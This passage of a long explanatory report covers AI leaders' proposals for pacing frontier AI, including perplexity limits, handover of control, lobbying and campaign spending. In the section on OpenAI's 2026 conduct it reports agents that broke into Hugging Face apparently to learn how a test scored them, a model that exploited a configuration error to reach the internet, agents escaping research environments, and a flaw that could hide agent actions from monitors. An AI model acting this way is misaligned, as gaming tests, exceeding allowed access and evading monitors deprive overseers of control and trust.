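Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. One is that companies' scores are hard to compare, because each company uses different test texts and training data and divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models each give the word "unhelpful" a probability of 1/8. If the first treats it as a single token, its perplexity on the word is 8. If the second splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although both models predicted the word equally well.

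Microsoft could compare its model with OpenAI's because it uses OpenAI's tokens and has access to OpenAI's test text. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, Suleyman suggested measuring uncertainty per byte of text, which would give both models in the example the same score.

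A more serious weakness is that perplexity does not measure progress made outside pretraining. Letting a model reason at length makes it much more capable but does not lower its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that time, OpenAI turned chatbots into reasoning models. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop just beyond GPT-4's score, they could have made nearly all of that progress without breaking the agreement. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which could close this gap, but it hasn't said which evaluations or how much they would count.

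Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Google DeepMind researchers have noted that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz doubts that the better score caused the breakthrough in mathematics, because many things about the models were improving at once.

The last of Pachocki's four concessions is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable even in principle, so log-perplexity can't reach zero. As models approach the minimum, their scores will fall more slowly, while each small gain may bring a larger increase in intelligence. This makes it hard to space a series of limits, because a drop of 0.02 might be harmless at one point on the scale and dangerous at another.

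This measure also does not match OpenAI's first principle. Altman and Brockman want to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, but perplexity compares a model's predictions with a piece of text, so even a perfect measurement would not show how far the model was ahead of its users.

The proposal still gave outsiders new information. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for pacing and hoped other companies would publish theirs. One of her colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity was a much better measure than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using the same computing power more efficiently. Anthropic has not published equivalent scores. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may prevent it from doing so before 14 December, when the quiet period after its share offering ends.

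### OpenAI's conduct in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scoring them. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were probably responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

Brockman told the DealBook audience that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August. On 18 August, Axios reported a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The pause covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

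In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, work resumed on 1 October, but the company did not announce this until 23 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found ways out that its engineers hadn't known about. The company fixed the weaknesses and kept the environments off the internet. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further problems in a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but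 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. The company carried on with later models and published a score for GPT-6.2 in November.

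Altman and Brockman say the September pause came at "a real competitive cost", though they give no figure. The pause is some evidence that OpenAI will stop when something goes wrong. Their second principle would have to change how a pause starts and ends. An accident caused this one, since there was no agreed threshold to trigger it, and OpenAI decided by itself when the repairs were good enough.

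Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was longer than either OpenAI pause and did not follow an incident. The company will wait beyond January if its security and alignment work isn't ready, according to Mynavi News. The number of weeks alone doesn't show which company gave up more, because Anthropic postponed a training run that had not begun, while OpenAI interrupted work already under way. Both companies also kept releasing advanced models after their heads called for slowing down, as The Washington Post observed.

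OpenAI was also under legal pressure when it made its proposals. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had failed to contain its experimental systems adequately, which OpenAI disputes. Pachocki's essay appeared six days later. The lawsuit may have affected the timing, but Altman had endorsed Amodei's call for pacing two months before the suit was filed.

### The two plans compared

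Amodei's and Altman's plans overlap more than their public quarrels suggest. Both want outside evaluators, shared standards, and stronger models held back until stronger safeguards are in place.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a slowdown | Completing a much more capable model starts a wait of 60 to 90 days; regulators can also stop a model whose safety lags behind its capability | Reaching an agreed capability threshold without adequate safeguards |
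| What is measured | Capabilities and risks, in tests by government agencies or licensed bodies | Perplexity, together with other evaluations |
| What allows work to continue | The end of the wait, unless an agency extends it, and sufficient safety for the model's capability | Proof of safeguards, starting with monitorability |
| Who enforces it | Government regulators, by law | Nobody named |

Amodei's waiting period would slow every generation of models a little. OpenAI's thresholds would let companies work at full speed until they reached a limit, then stop them until the safeguards were ready. If it took two years to find a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, a company at the limit would wait two years. Amodei also proposes capability thresholds, which could have the same effect. Neither plan gives a figure for any threshold.

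They also address recursive self-improvement at different stages. Amodei restricts what a company may do with a new model for its first two or three months. Pachocki worries that AI could transform pretraining long before it automates the whole research process. A model that had completed Amodei's wait could produce such a breakthrough the following week, but a limit on perplexity would apply however the company made the discovery. That limit would do little about better reasoning methods, whereas Amodei's wait covers any much more capable model.

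Altman and Brockman differ most deeply from Amodei over what should happen if researchers solve alignment. Amodei wants to slow down until safety catches up, so solving alignment would remove his main reason for slowing down. Altman and Brockman would still want a limit, because they think people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned AI. They also say that limits should loosen as confidence in safety grows, so the practical difference depends on how much loosening they would accept. They leave that to society, without saying how society should decide.

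Altman and Brockman are less specific about enforcement than they were in 2023, when they described an international inspectorate. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported, and later that month Altman urged countries at the UN Security Council to adopt shared standards. But the November statement does not connect its limits to any such law. Altman instead presented perplexity as a way to advance the White House Accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

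A voluntary limit is fragile because a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat first. Publishing scores helps only if outsiders can check them, since a company could test its model on an unsuitable text or report an older version's score. The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit could check for this, and Amodei's regulators could act on the evaluators' findings. Amodei's enforcement and Pachocki's measure would therefore work better together than alone.

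Some politicians think both plans are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Altman and Brockman come close to this position, saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future. But their plan would have the companies agree on when that danger had arrived, while Casar wants to settle it by law.

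### The quarrel over handover

Altman's other dispute with Anthropic is about whether people should gradually pass major decisions to AI. On 16 November he said it would be a terrible sales pitch to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for life as a "labrador", pampered by machines but with no say over the future. Two days later, at the DealBook Summit, he said people were talking more and more about a gradual handover of control to AI, which he and Brockman both considered a terrible idea. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето* reports that Altman and Brockman disagreed about how to prevent it.

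One of Altman's complaints in his early November post on X was about a future in which people do whatever AI systems consider worthy of reward. He did not name Amodei, but the complaint closely matches a passage in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to what they judge worth rewarding, with that judgement ultimately derived from human values.

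In the passage, Amodei is speculating about what might replace wages once AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people. He mentions the idea alongside others, including a universal basic income, and says they all have many potential problems. He doesn't recommend it, but he considers it an option worth considering, while Altman rejects it outright.

Two shorter remarks have also counted against Amodei. According to an AFP report in Tahiti Infos, *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"* (2026), he predicted in late 2024 that AI systems would give orders to humans, and told The New York Times in February 2026 that in vital cases "we" really want to hand over to AI. The first remark is a prediction, and *Machines of Loving Grace* describes something similar, an AI that can direct people in work such as running experiments, which is very different from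 governing them. The second sounds more like an endorsement, but a person can want AI to take over a medical diagnosis without wanting it to govern.

The quarrel escalated on 25 November, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei agreed that humans will and should safely hand authority to AI instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* says that Axios relied on people familiar with internal discussions. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that the idea was a "silent consensus" and extremely common among AI safety workers, though not all of them welcome it. Ball works for a competitor and Axios' other sources were anonymous, so their accounts are weak evidence of what Amodei wants, though they may be accurate about some of the staff.

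Anthropic replied that Amodei had repeatedly called for human control of AI, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei answered the same day in a long post, printed in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised better and faster decisions than democracy does. Even if they were right, he wrote, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security.

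Amodei also distinguishes governing from carrying out tasks. He thinks AI should often do whole jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but wants limits where automation could cause serious unemployment or let AI improve faster than people can control. He sees no significant difference on this between himself and other AI leaders, since their companies sell similar products. He thinks some of them repeat slogans about human control as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".

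His post is strong evidence against the charge that he wants AI to rule, because it repeats what he wrote in several earlier essays. It is less satisfactory on his past remarks, which AFP notes he did not address. He is right that OpenAI sells much the same automation as Anthropic, but that similarity doesn't settle whether there should be a limit on how far AI surpasses people. Altman has taken a position on that question that Amodei has not.

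The dispute has mostly concerned deliberately handing control to AI, although Altman also warned at DealBook about doing so by accident. A company might let an AI system approve its spending because the system is quicker, and its competitors might do the same to keep up. Some years later, nobody in those companies may know enough to overrule the system. Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026) explains that such commercial pressure can shift decisions to AI without anybody choosing to give up control.

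AI development may be the nearest example. AFP, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Amodei accepts that it would be unsafe to let Claude build its successors alone, but he has not said how much human involvement is enough. A perplexity limit would not settle that either, because it restricts how capable a model becomes and leaves companies free to decide how much authority to give it.

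## Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis: other views on pace and control

Amodei and Altman both think people can keep control of AI if companies slow down at the right moments. Elon Musk supports slowing down but doubts that people will stay in control for long. Mark Zuckerberg thinks that each company can set its own pace and that spreading AI widely will do more for safety than a joint slowdown. Demis Hassabis wants a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown if its tests uncovered serious dangers.

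### Musk's warnings and his own AI company

Musk has warned about AI since before OpenAI existed. In 2014 he compared developing it to summoning a demon, a remark that Afifi-Sabet revisited in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (2026). In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised the letter.

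Musk registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter came out, so he was preparing to compete before he knew whether anyone would pause. No leading company stopped, and he announced xAI in July. A sympathetic observer could say that he joined the race to influence where it went, much as Amodei did, but the timing makes it harder to argue that he joined because he had failed to halt it.

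Musk's support for Amodei's plan in September 2026 committed him to very little. He replied within hours that he agreed, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, while Altman also promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. xAI might even gain from a slowdown, since a limit that held back the leaders would give it time to catch up. In August, Musk told the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that his company had bought for $60 billion, that Grok was far behind its competitors and Anthropic was clearly in the lead, according to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*.

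SpaceX earns a great deal from Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, and that these payments made up roughly 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX has been training its own Grok-5 at one of the same sites. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Musk could slow Anthropic down by taking the chips back. But in July he promised never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’*.

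In February, Musk called Anthropic's models "misanthropic and evil". His company and Anthropic signed the lease in May, and in July, after the money arrived, he said he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic. He took back his prediction that Anthropic would fail, but not his complaint about its values.

### Why Musk expects people to lose control

Musk told The Economist that AI could surpass the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years, and that people could lose control of it within ten. He called it an illusion to think anyone could control something so much cleverer. According to Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı*, he said that people might end up in the position chimpanzees are in now relative to humans. He was predicting that people would no longer make the decisions, not that robots would conquer the world.

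Musk has also said for more than a decade that people will become "like pet Labradors" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Altman used the same image in November to describe a future he said people should refuse. Musk treats it as a forecast, though he has backed technology to connect the brain to computers so that people might keep some advantage.

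Musk said in the same interview that if a button existed that could stop AI, nobody should press it. He accepts that the risk of catastrophe is above zero but thinks extraordinary abundance is the most likely outcome. His position is compatible with supporting Amodei, who also opposes stopping. It is harder to reconcile with Amodei's reason for slowing down, which is that the extra time would help people stay in control.

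Musk has suggested a few ways to improve the odds of a good outcome from AI. In October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson, "I hope the AI is nice to us," and asked for more stories in which AI turns out well. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* reports his explanation that models learn from internet text, much of which describes machines turning on people. A model trained on many such stories might imitate them. But developers choose their training data and could filter the stories out, so asking for happier fiction seems a roundabout remedy.

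In his speech to Cursor's staff, Musk argued that because humans can't control AI, his company must be the first to build technology that controls it automatically. But somebody would still have to make sure the controlling system was safe. His argument also favors faster development, yet a month later he endorsed slowing down.

His most practical idea is for rival companies to inspect one another's models before release. The leading companies would meet every few weeks to discuss safety, and the government would step in if one of them ignored a serious warning, according to Mediafax's *Elon Musk*. Rivals have the skills to find faults in a model and a motive to report them, but they also have a motive to exaggerate those faults to delay a competitor. If companies already withhold trade secrets from neutral evaluators, they are unlikely to show more to each other.

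Musk wrote on 22 November, ten weeks after he backed Amodei, that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg thinks it would be a mistake to build one superintelligence to look after everybody. In a July 2025 letter he called for "personal superintelligence" and criticised people in the industry who, he said, wanted AI to do all valuable work while humanity lived on a dole, as Jackson (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’*. He argued his case more fully in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026.

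Zuckerberg argues there that because people want different things, no AI can align with everyone's values at once. A single superintelligence would therefore have to favour some people over others, however well its developers had trained it. He would give everyone their own superintelligence and rely on people to keep each other in check, as they do in a democracy. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now.

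He makes the same argument about hacking. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix weaknesses first. He points out that companies dealing with incidents like the attack on Hugging Face have used widely available open models to patch their systems. Amodei had taken the same attack as a reason to slow down.

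This is a good argument against giving one company or government all the power. It is less convincing where attacking is easier than defending. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but developing and distributing a vaccine against a new virus takes months. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, though he admits there are few precedents. He also expects law enforcement and the military to have more computing power than individuals and, in some cases, more advanced models. The balance would then depend partly on institutions that hold stronger AI than everyone else, which is the kind of concentration he warns about.

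Meta's own role is another difficulty. Zuckerberg plans to offer billions of people free versions of a personal agent that works day and night, and to auction extra computing power. Everyone might have a superintelligent lawyer, but Meta would run a great many of those lawyers. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes the future he envisions as good mainly for Meta.

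Open models would reduce this dependence. Once a company releases a model's weights, anybody can download and run it, so the company can't later cut people off. It also can't recall the model if it proves dangerous, and users can train away the safeguards. Zuckerberg still argues that open systems are safer because more people can find and fix their flaws, but in 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Jackson adds a commercial reason for caution: the Chinese company DeepSeek had built better and cheaper models on Meta's open ones.

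Wide distribution also doesn't make an AI obey the person who uses it, so if alignment fails, giving everyone a superintelligence would spread the failure along with the benefits. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to arrange a pause.

### Can each company set its own pace?

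On 15 September, three days after Amodei published his plan, Zuckerberg wrote on X that every company has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely. He expects trust and alignment to distinguish one company's agents from another's, because nobody will want an agent that ignores instructions. Companies are also liable for the harm their models cause. He also supports independent evaluators and says Meta already uses them in several areas (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

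Zuckerberg's example was Meta's Muse agent, which the company held back for several months to make it safer. He pointed out that Meta had not asked its competitors to wait first, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). The remark is a fair challenge to Amodei and Altman, since a company that believes its model is unsafe can delay it without its competitors' agreement.

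Customers, however, punish only the failures they notice. They will drop an agent that books the wrong flight, but they may never learn that an agent harmed someone else, and they can't judge a model that a company uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test and had no customers. Liability is also limited, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

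It is also unclear how much of the Muse delay was due to safety. *Meta Is Delaying Its ‘Superintelligent’ AI Model After Performance Issues* (Small, 2026) reports that Meta put off an earlier model, code-named Avocado, in March because it trailed competitors in internal tests. After reorganising the company around AI agents, Zuckerberg told staff that the agents were developing more slowly than he had expected, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*. Wang later said Zuckerberg had meant the whole industry. These reports don't contradict Zuckerberg's account of the Muse delay, but Meta had less to lose by waiting if the model was unfinished.

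Zuckerberg made one proposal that bears directly on recursive self-improvement. He said that companies should devote the "significant majority" of their computing power to serving people, and that Meta had committed to this. The commitment limits the share of computing power left for research, but not the total amount research can use. If a company with 100 units of computing power uses 40 for research, then grows to 1,000 units and cuts research to 20%, research gets 200 units, five times as many as before. Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and Wang has said that the model after Avocado uses about ten times as much computing power.

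Zuckerberg also proposed in August that companies share partly trained versions of new models with the government. Officials could then find and repair weaknesses in important systems before the finished model was released. He chose this measure because it would not slow development.

### Wang against a handover

Alexandr Wang sounded more alarmed than Zuckerberg when he wrote about superintelligence on 22 November. The day before, an Anthropic mathematician had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians were still checking the proof, according to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026).

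Wang reasoned that if AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the hardest problem people have ever set themselves, a lack of intelligence no longer holds it back. It still needs specialised knowledge, technical infrastructure and the chance to run experiments. He considered AI research less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so he expected AI to be able to do that research and improve itself soon. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", as Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reported.

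The argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to AI research. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but testing an idea for training a model may take weeks of expensive experiments, and the results can be ambiguous. In a study of Anthropic published the same month, METR found no evidence that AI had made highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. However, the study covered this autumn's models, while Wang was writing about the next year.

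Wang also wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Mills lists this among attacks on a view common inside Anthropic, though Wang didn't name the company. Wang called it "lazy thinking" to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task left is making it safe. He said companies would have to take "meaningfully different actions" to give people more say in how AI affects them.

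ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a second post, in which Wang listed mostly familiar steps Meta was taking, including the Muse delay, the White House Accord and Zuckerberg's promise about computing power. He said Meta was investing more in safety every day, but he announced no new limit on self-improvement.

Zuckerberg seems less worried than Wang about whether people can control AI. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that in September he agreed with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang had argued that people can control AI because they build it, and that this makes new regulation or a slowdown less necessary. Two months later, Wang asked how anyone could oversee an AI 1,000 times more capable than a human. Zuckerberg controls Meta, so his view is more likely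 to set its pace.

### Hassabis and the standards body

Demis Hassabis expects AI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive ten times faster. In his summer 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that nobody knows what will happen and that "cautious optimism" is the right response. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* quotes the passage. Hassabis thinks competition is advancing AI faster than researchers can understand its risks.

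He proposed a US standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA polices American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a federal agency supervises it. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, Hassabis's version would work as follows:

1. The body would use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.
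2. Companies would voluntarily share a frontier model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body would test it for dangers in cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to get around its safeguards. It would update these tests every quarter.
4. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would apply to open and closed models from any country.

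According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, the companies could coordinate a slowdown if the tests uncovered major risks. Hassabis hopes the American body would lead to shared international standards. China has instead called for a global organisation open to all countries. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions whether foreign companies would accept an American test except to gain access to the US market. Open models make an American test even harder to enforce, because once a developer abroad has published the weights, people in the United States can copy them regardless of the test result.

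In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Mowshowitz quotes two critics of Hassabis's proposal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. That is a little harsh, since a model that failed a mandatory test could not go on sale in the United States. The researcher Aaron Scher called the proposal far too little, too late. Both also thought Hassabis played down the stakes by writing only that "experts disagree". Soares said some experts put the chance of total catastrophe at about 5% and others at 50% or more.

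Hassabis's test would come shortly before release, so, unlike Amodei's rules, it would not cover the months when a company may use a new model internally.

Google has made two voluntary commitments. It has had a Frontier Safety Framework since 2024, which links stronger safeguards to capability levels, and it signed the White House Accord with its competitors. While Anthropic was preparing to postpone its next training run, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Under Hassabis's 30-day rule, the standards body would have had to examine several of them at once. The releases show that Google kept up its pace, but they are weaker evidence about Hassabis himself because his superiors could overrule him.

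### The leaders side by side

Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed training itself. Meta delayed a release, which left it free to keep improving the model in the meantime.

| Leader | View on pace | Condition for slowing | Who should enforce it | Costly action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Slow the frontier together, without stopping | A much more capable model, or safety that lags behind capability | Government regulators, by law | Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks |
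| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman | Keep building within agreed limits | Reaching a capability threshold without adequate safeguards | Nobody named | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days |
| Elon Musk | Supports pacing but would not stop AI | A serious warning from a rival company | Rival companies first, then government | None known |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Each company sets its own pace | The company's own model is not yet safe | The company, under pressure from customers and the courts | Meta held back Muse for several months, by its own account |
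| Alexandr Wang | The next year is critical | Self-improvement without limits | Mainly the companies' leaders | The same delay of Muse |
| Demis Hassabis | Cautious optimism, with more time for safety | Tests that uncover major risks | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | None known |

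## What the companies lobby for, and what they spend on elections

The leaders' essays describe laws that don't exist yet, but legislators have written bills that the companies have had to support, oppose or keep quiet about. Some companies and executives have also funded election campaigns, so readers can compare what they say they want with what they fund.

### State bills and federal preemption

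California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster.

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the United States should license the most powerful models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers out of the state. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic asked for changes, including an end to the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After the bill's author, Scott Wiener, accepted many of them, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he stopped short of endorsing it. Musk said California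 should probably pass it, although it would have applied to xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required less, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but they don't have to hire auditors. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had already accepted similar federal or European commitments. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. xAI later sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to describe their training data.

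New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. It requires developers to publish their safety measures and report critical incidents, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). An earlier version would also have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the milder law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.

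OpenAI first supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, but after employees objected, it dropped that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315, as reported in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The company suggested that SB 315, the RAISE Act and SB 53 could together set the standard for a federal law. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, calls this approach "reverse federalism".

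California's SB 813 offered companies a bargain similar to the one in the bill OpenAI abandoned. The original 2025 version would have had the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over harm. This could raise standards if the certifiers were strict, but developers would choose and pay their certifier, which would give it a reason to be lenient.

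Federal preemption would affect all these bills at once, because a national law would stop states from making or enforcing their own rules on the same matter. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws. The House of Representatives later passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and lobbyists for Google and Meta urged the Senate to agree. Amodei called the ban "too blunt", and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

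Whether preemption weakens regulation depends on what replaces the state laws. A strong federal law would protect the public while sparing companies from following 50 sets of rules, but a ban on state laws with no federal law to replace them would leave only voluntary promises. A company that says it supports national regulation could mean either.

Federal lobbying disclosures show how much a company spent and which bills its lobbyists discussed, but not which side they took. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025 and Google's parent more than $10 million. OpenAI and Anthropic reported roughly $3 million each. Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, advertising and competition, so their totals overstate what they spend on AI lobbying.

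### Chips, the Pentagon and the White House

Altman describes the AI race as a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments. Amodei largely agrees, but Anthropic has pressed harder for tighter export controls on advanced chips, according to Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*. The controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so its lobbying fits both its stated fears and its commercial interests.

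Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is more revealing because the company stood to lose from it. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to companies linked to foreign adversaries.

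OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Altman had said he shared Anthropic's two limits, and he said the new contract respected them. Critics replied that the contract relied on existing law, which might permit some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to rule out. OpenAI added more explicit wording a few days later, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

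Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up business for at least some of its principles. It also shows that a company's refusal may achieve little by itself, because the government found another supplier the same day.

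The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which has no legal force, was much less demanding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to strengthen their internal controls and work with "independent auditors". They also promised to make sure their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Brockman signed for OpenAI.

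Trump said after meeting the executives that the industry should police itself because "they love our country". The leading AI executives had given more than $220 million to Trump's super PAC and to projects associated with him, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, cited by Common Dreams. Public Citizen thinks the executives bought their influence over the rules. The donations show that they had access, but Trump also had other reasons for opposing AI regulation, so it is unclear how much difference the money made.

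### How a super PAC works

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give money to a campaign or coordinate with candidates. Instead, it buys its own advertising for or against a candidate, which the law calls an independent expenditure. Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, which let corporations spend freely on elections. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

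Many super PACs work alongside nonprofits called 501(c)(4)s, after a section of the tax code. These nonprofits can run advertisements about an issue and don't have to name their donors. They can also give money to a super PAC, which then names the nonprofit in its report but not the nonprofit's donors. Critics call money given this way "dark money".

Transfers between committees make the totals easy to misread. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, had paid out $52.16 million by 14 October 2026, but $47 million of that went to other committees, according to Libnanews. If a super PAC sends $10 million to a sister committee that spends it on advertising, adding the two committees' payments together gives $20 million, even though only $10 million was spent on advertising.

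The AI groups copied a strategy that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the strategy as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who want stricter rules, and supporting friendly candidates in both parties. Even unspent money in such a fund can have an effect, because a legislator who has seen the fund used against a colleague may decide to leave the industry alone.

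### Who gave, and to whom

Leading the Future started in August 2025 to elect candidates who favour light regulation and one national set of rules. Its first *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers the rest of that year and lists nearly all the money as coming from two sources. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave $25 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The search company Perplexity gave $100,000. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave another $25 million between them in February 2026.

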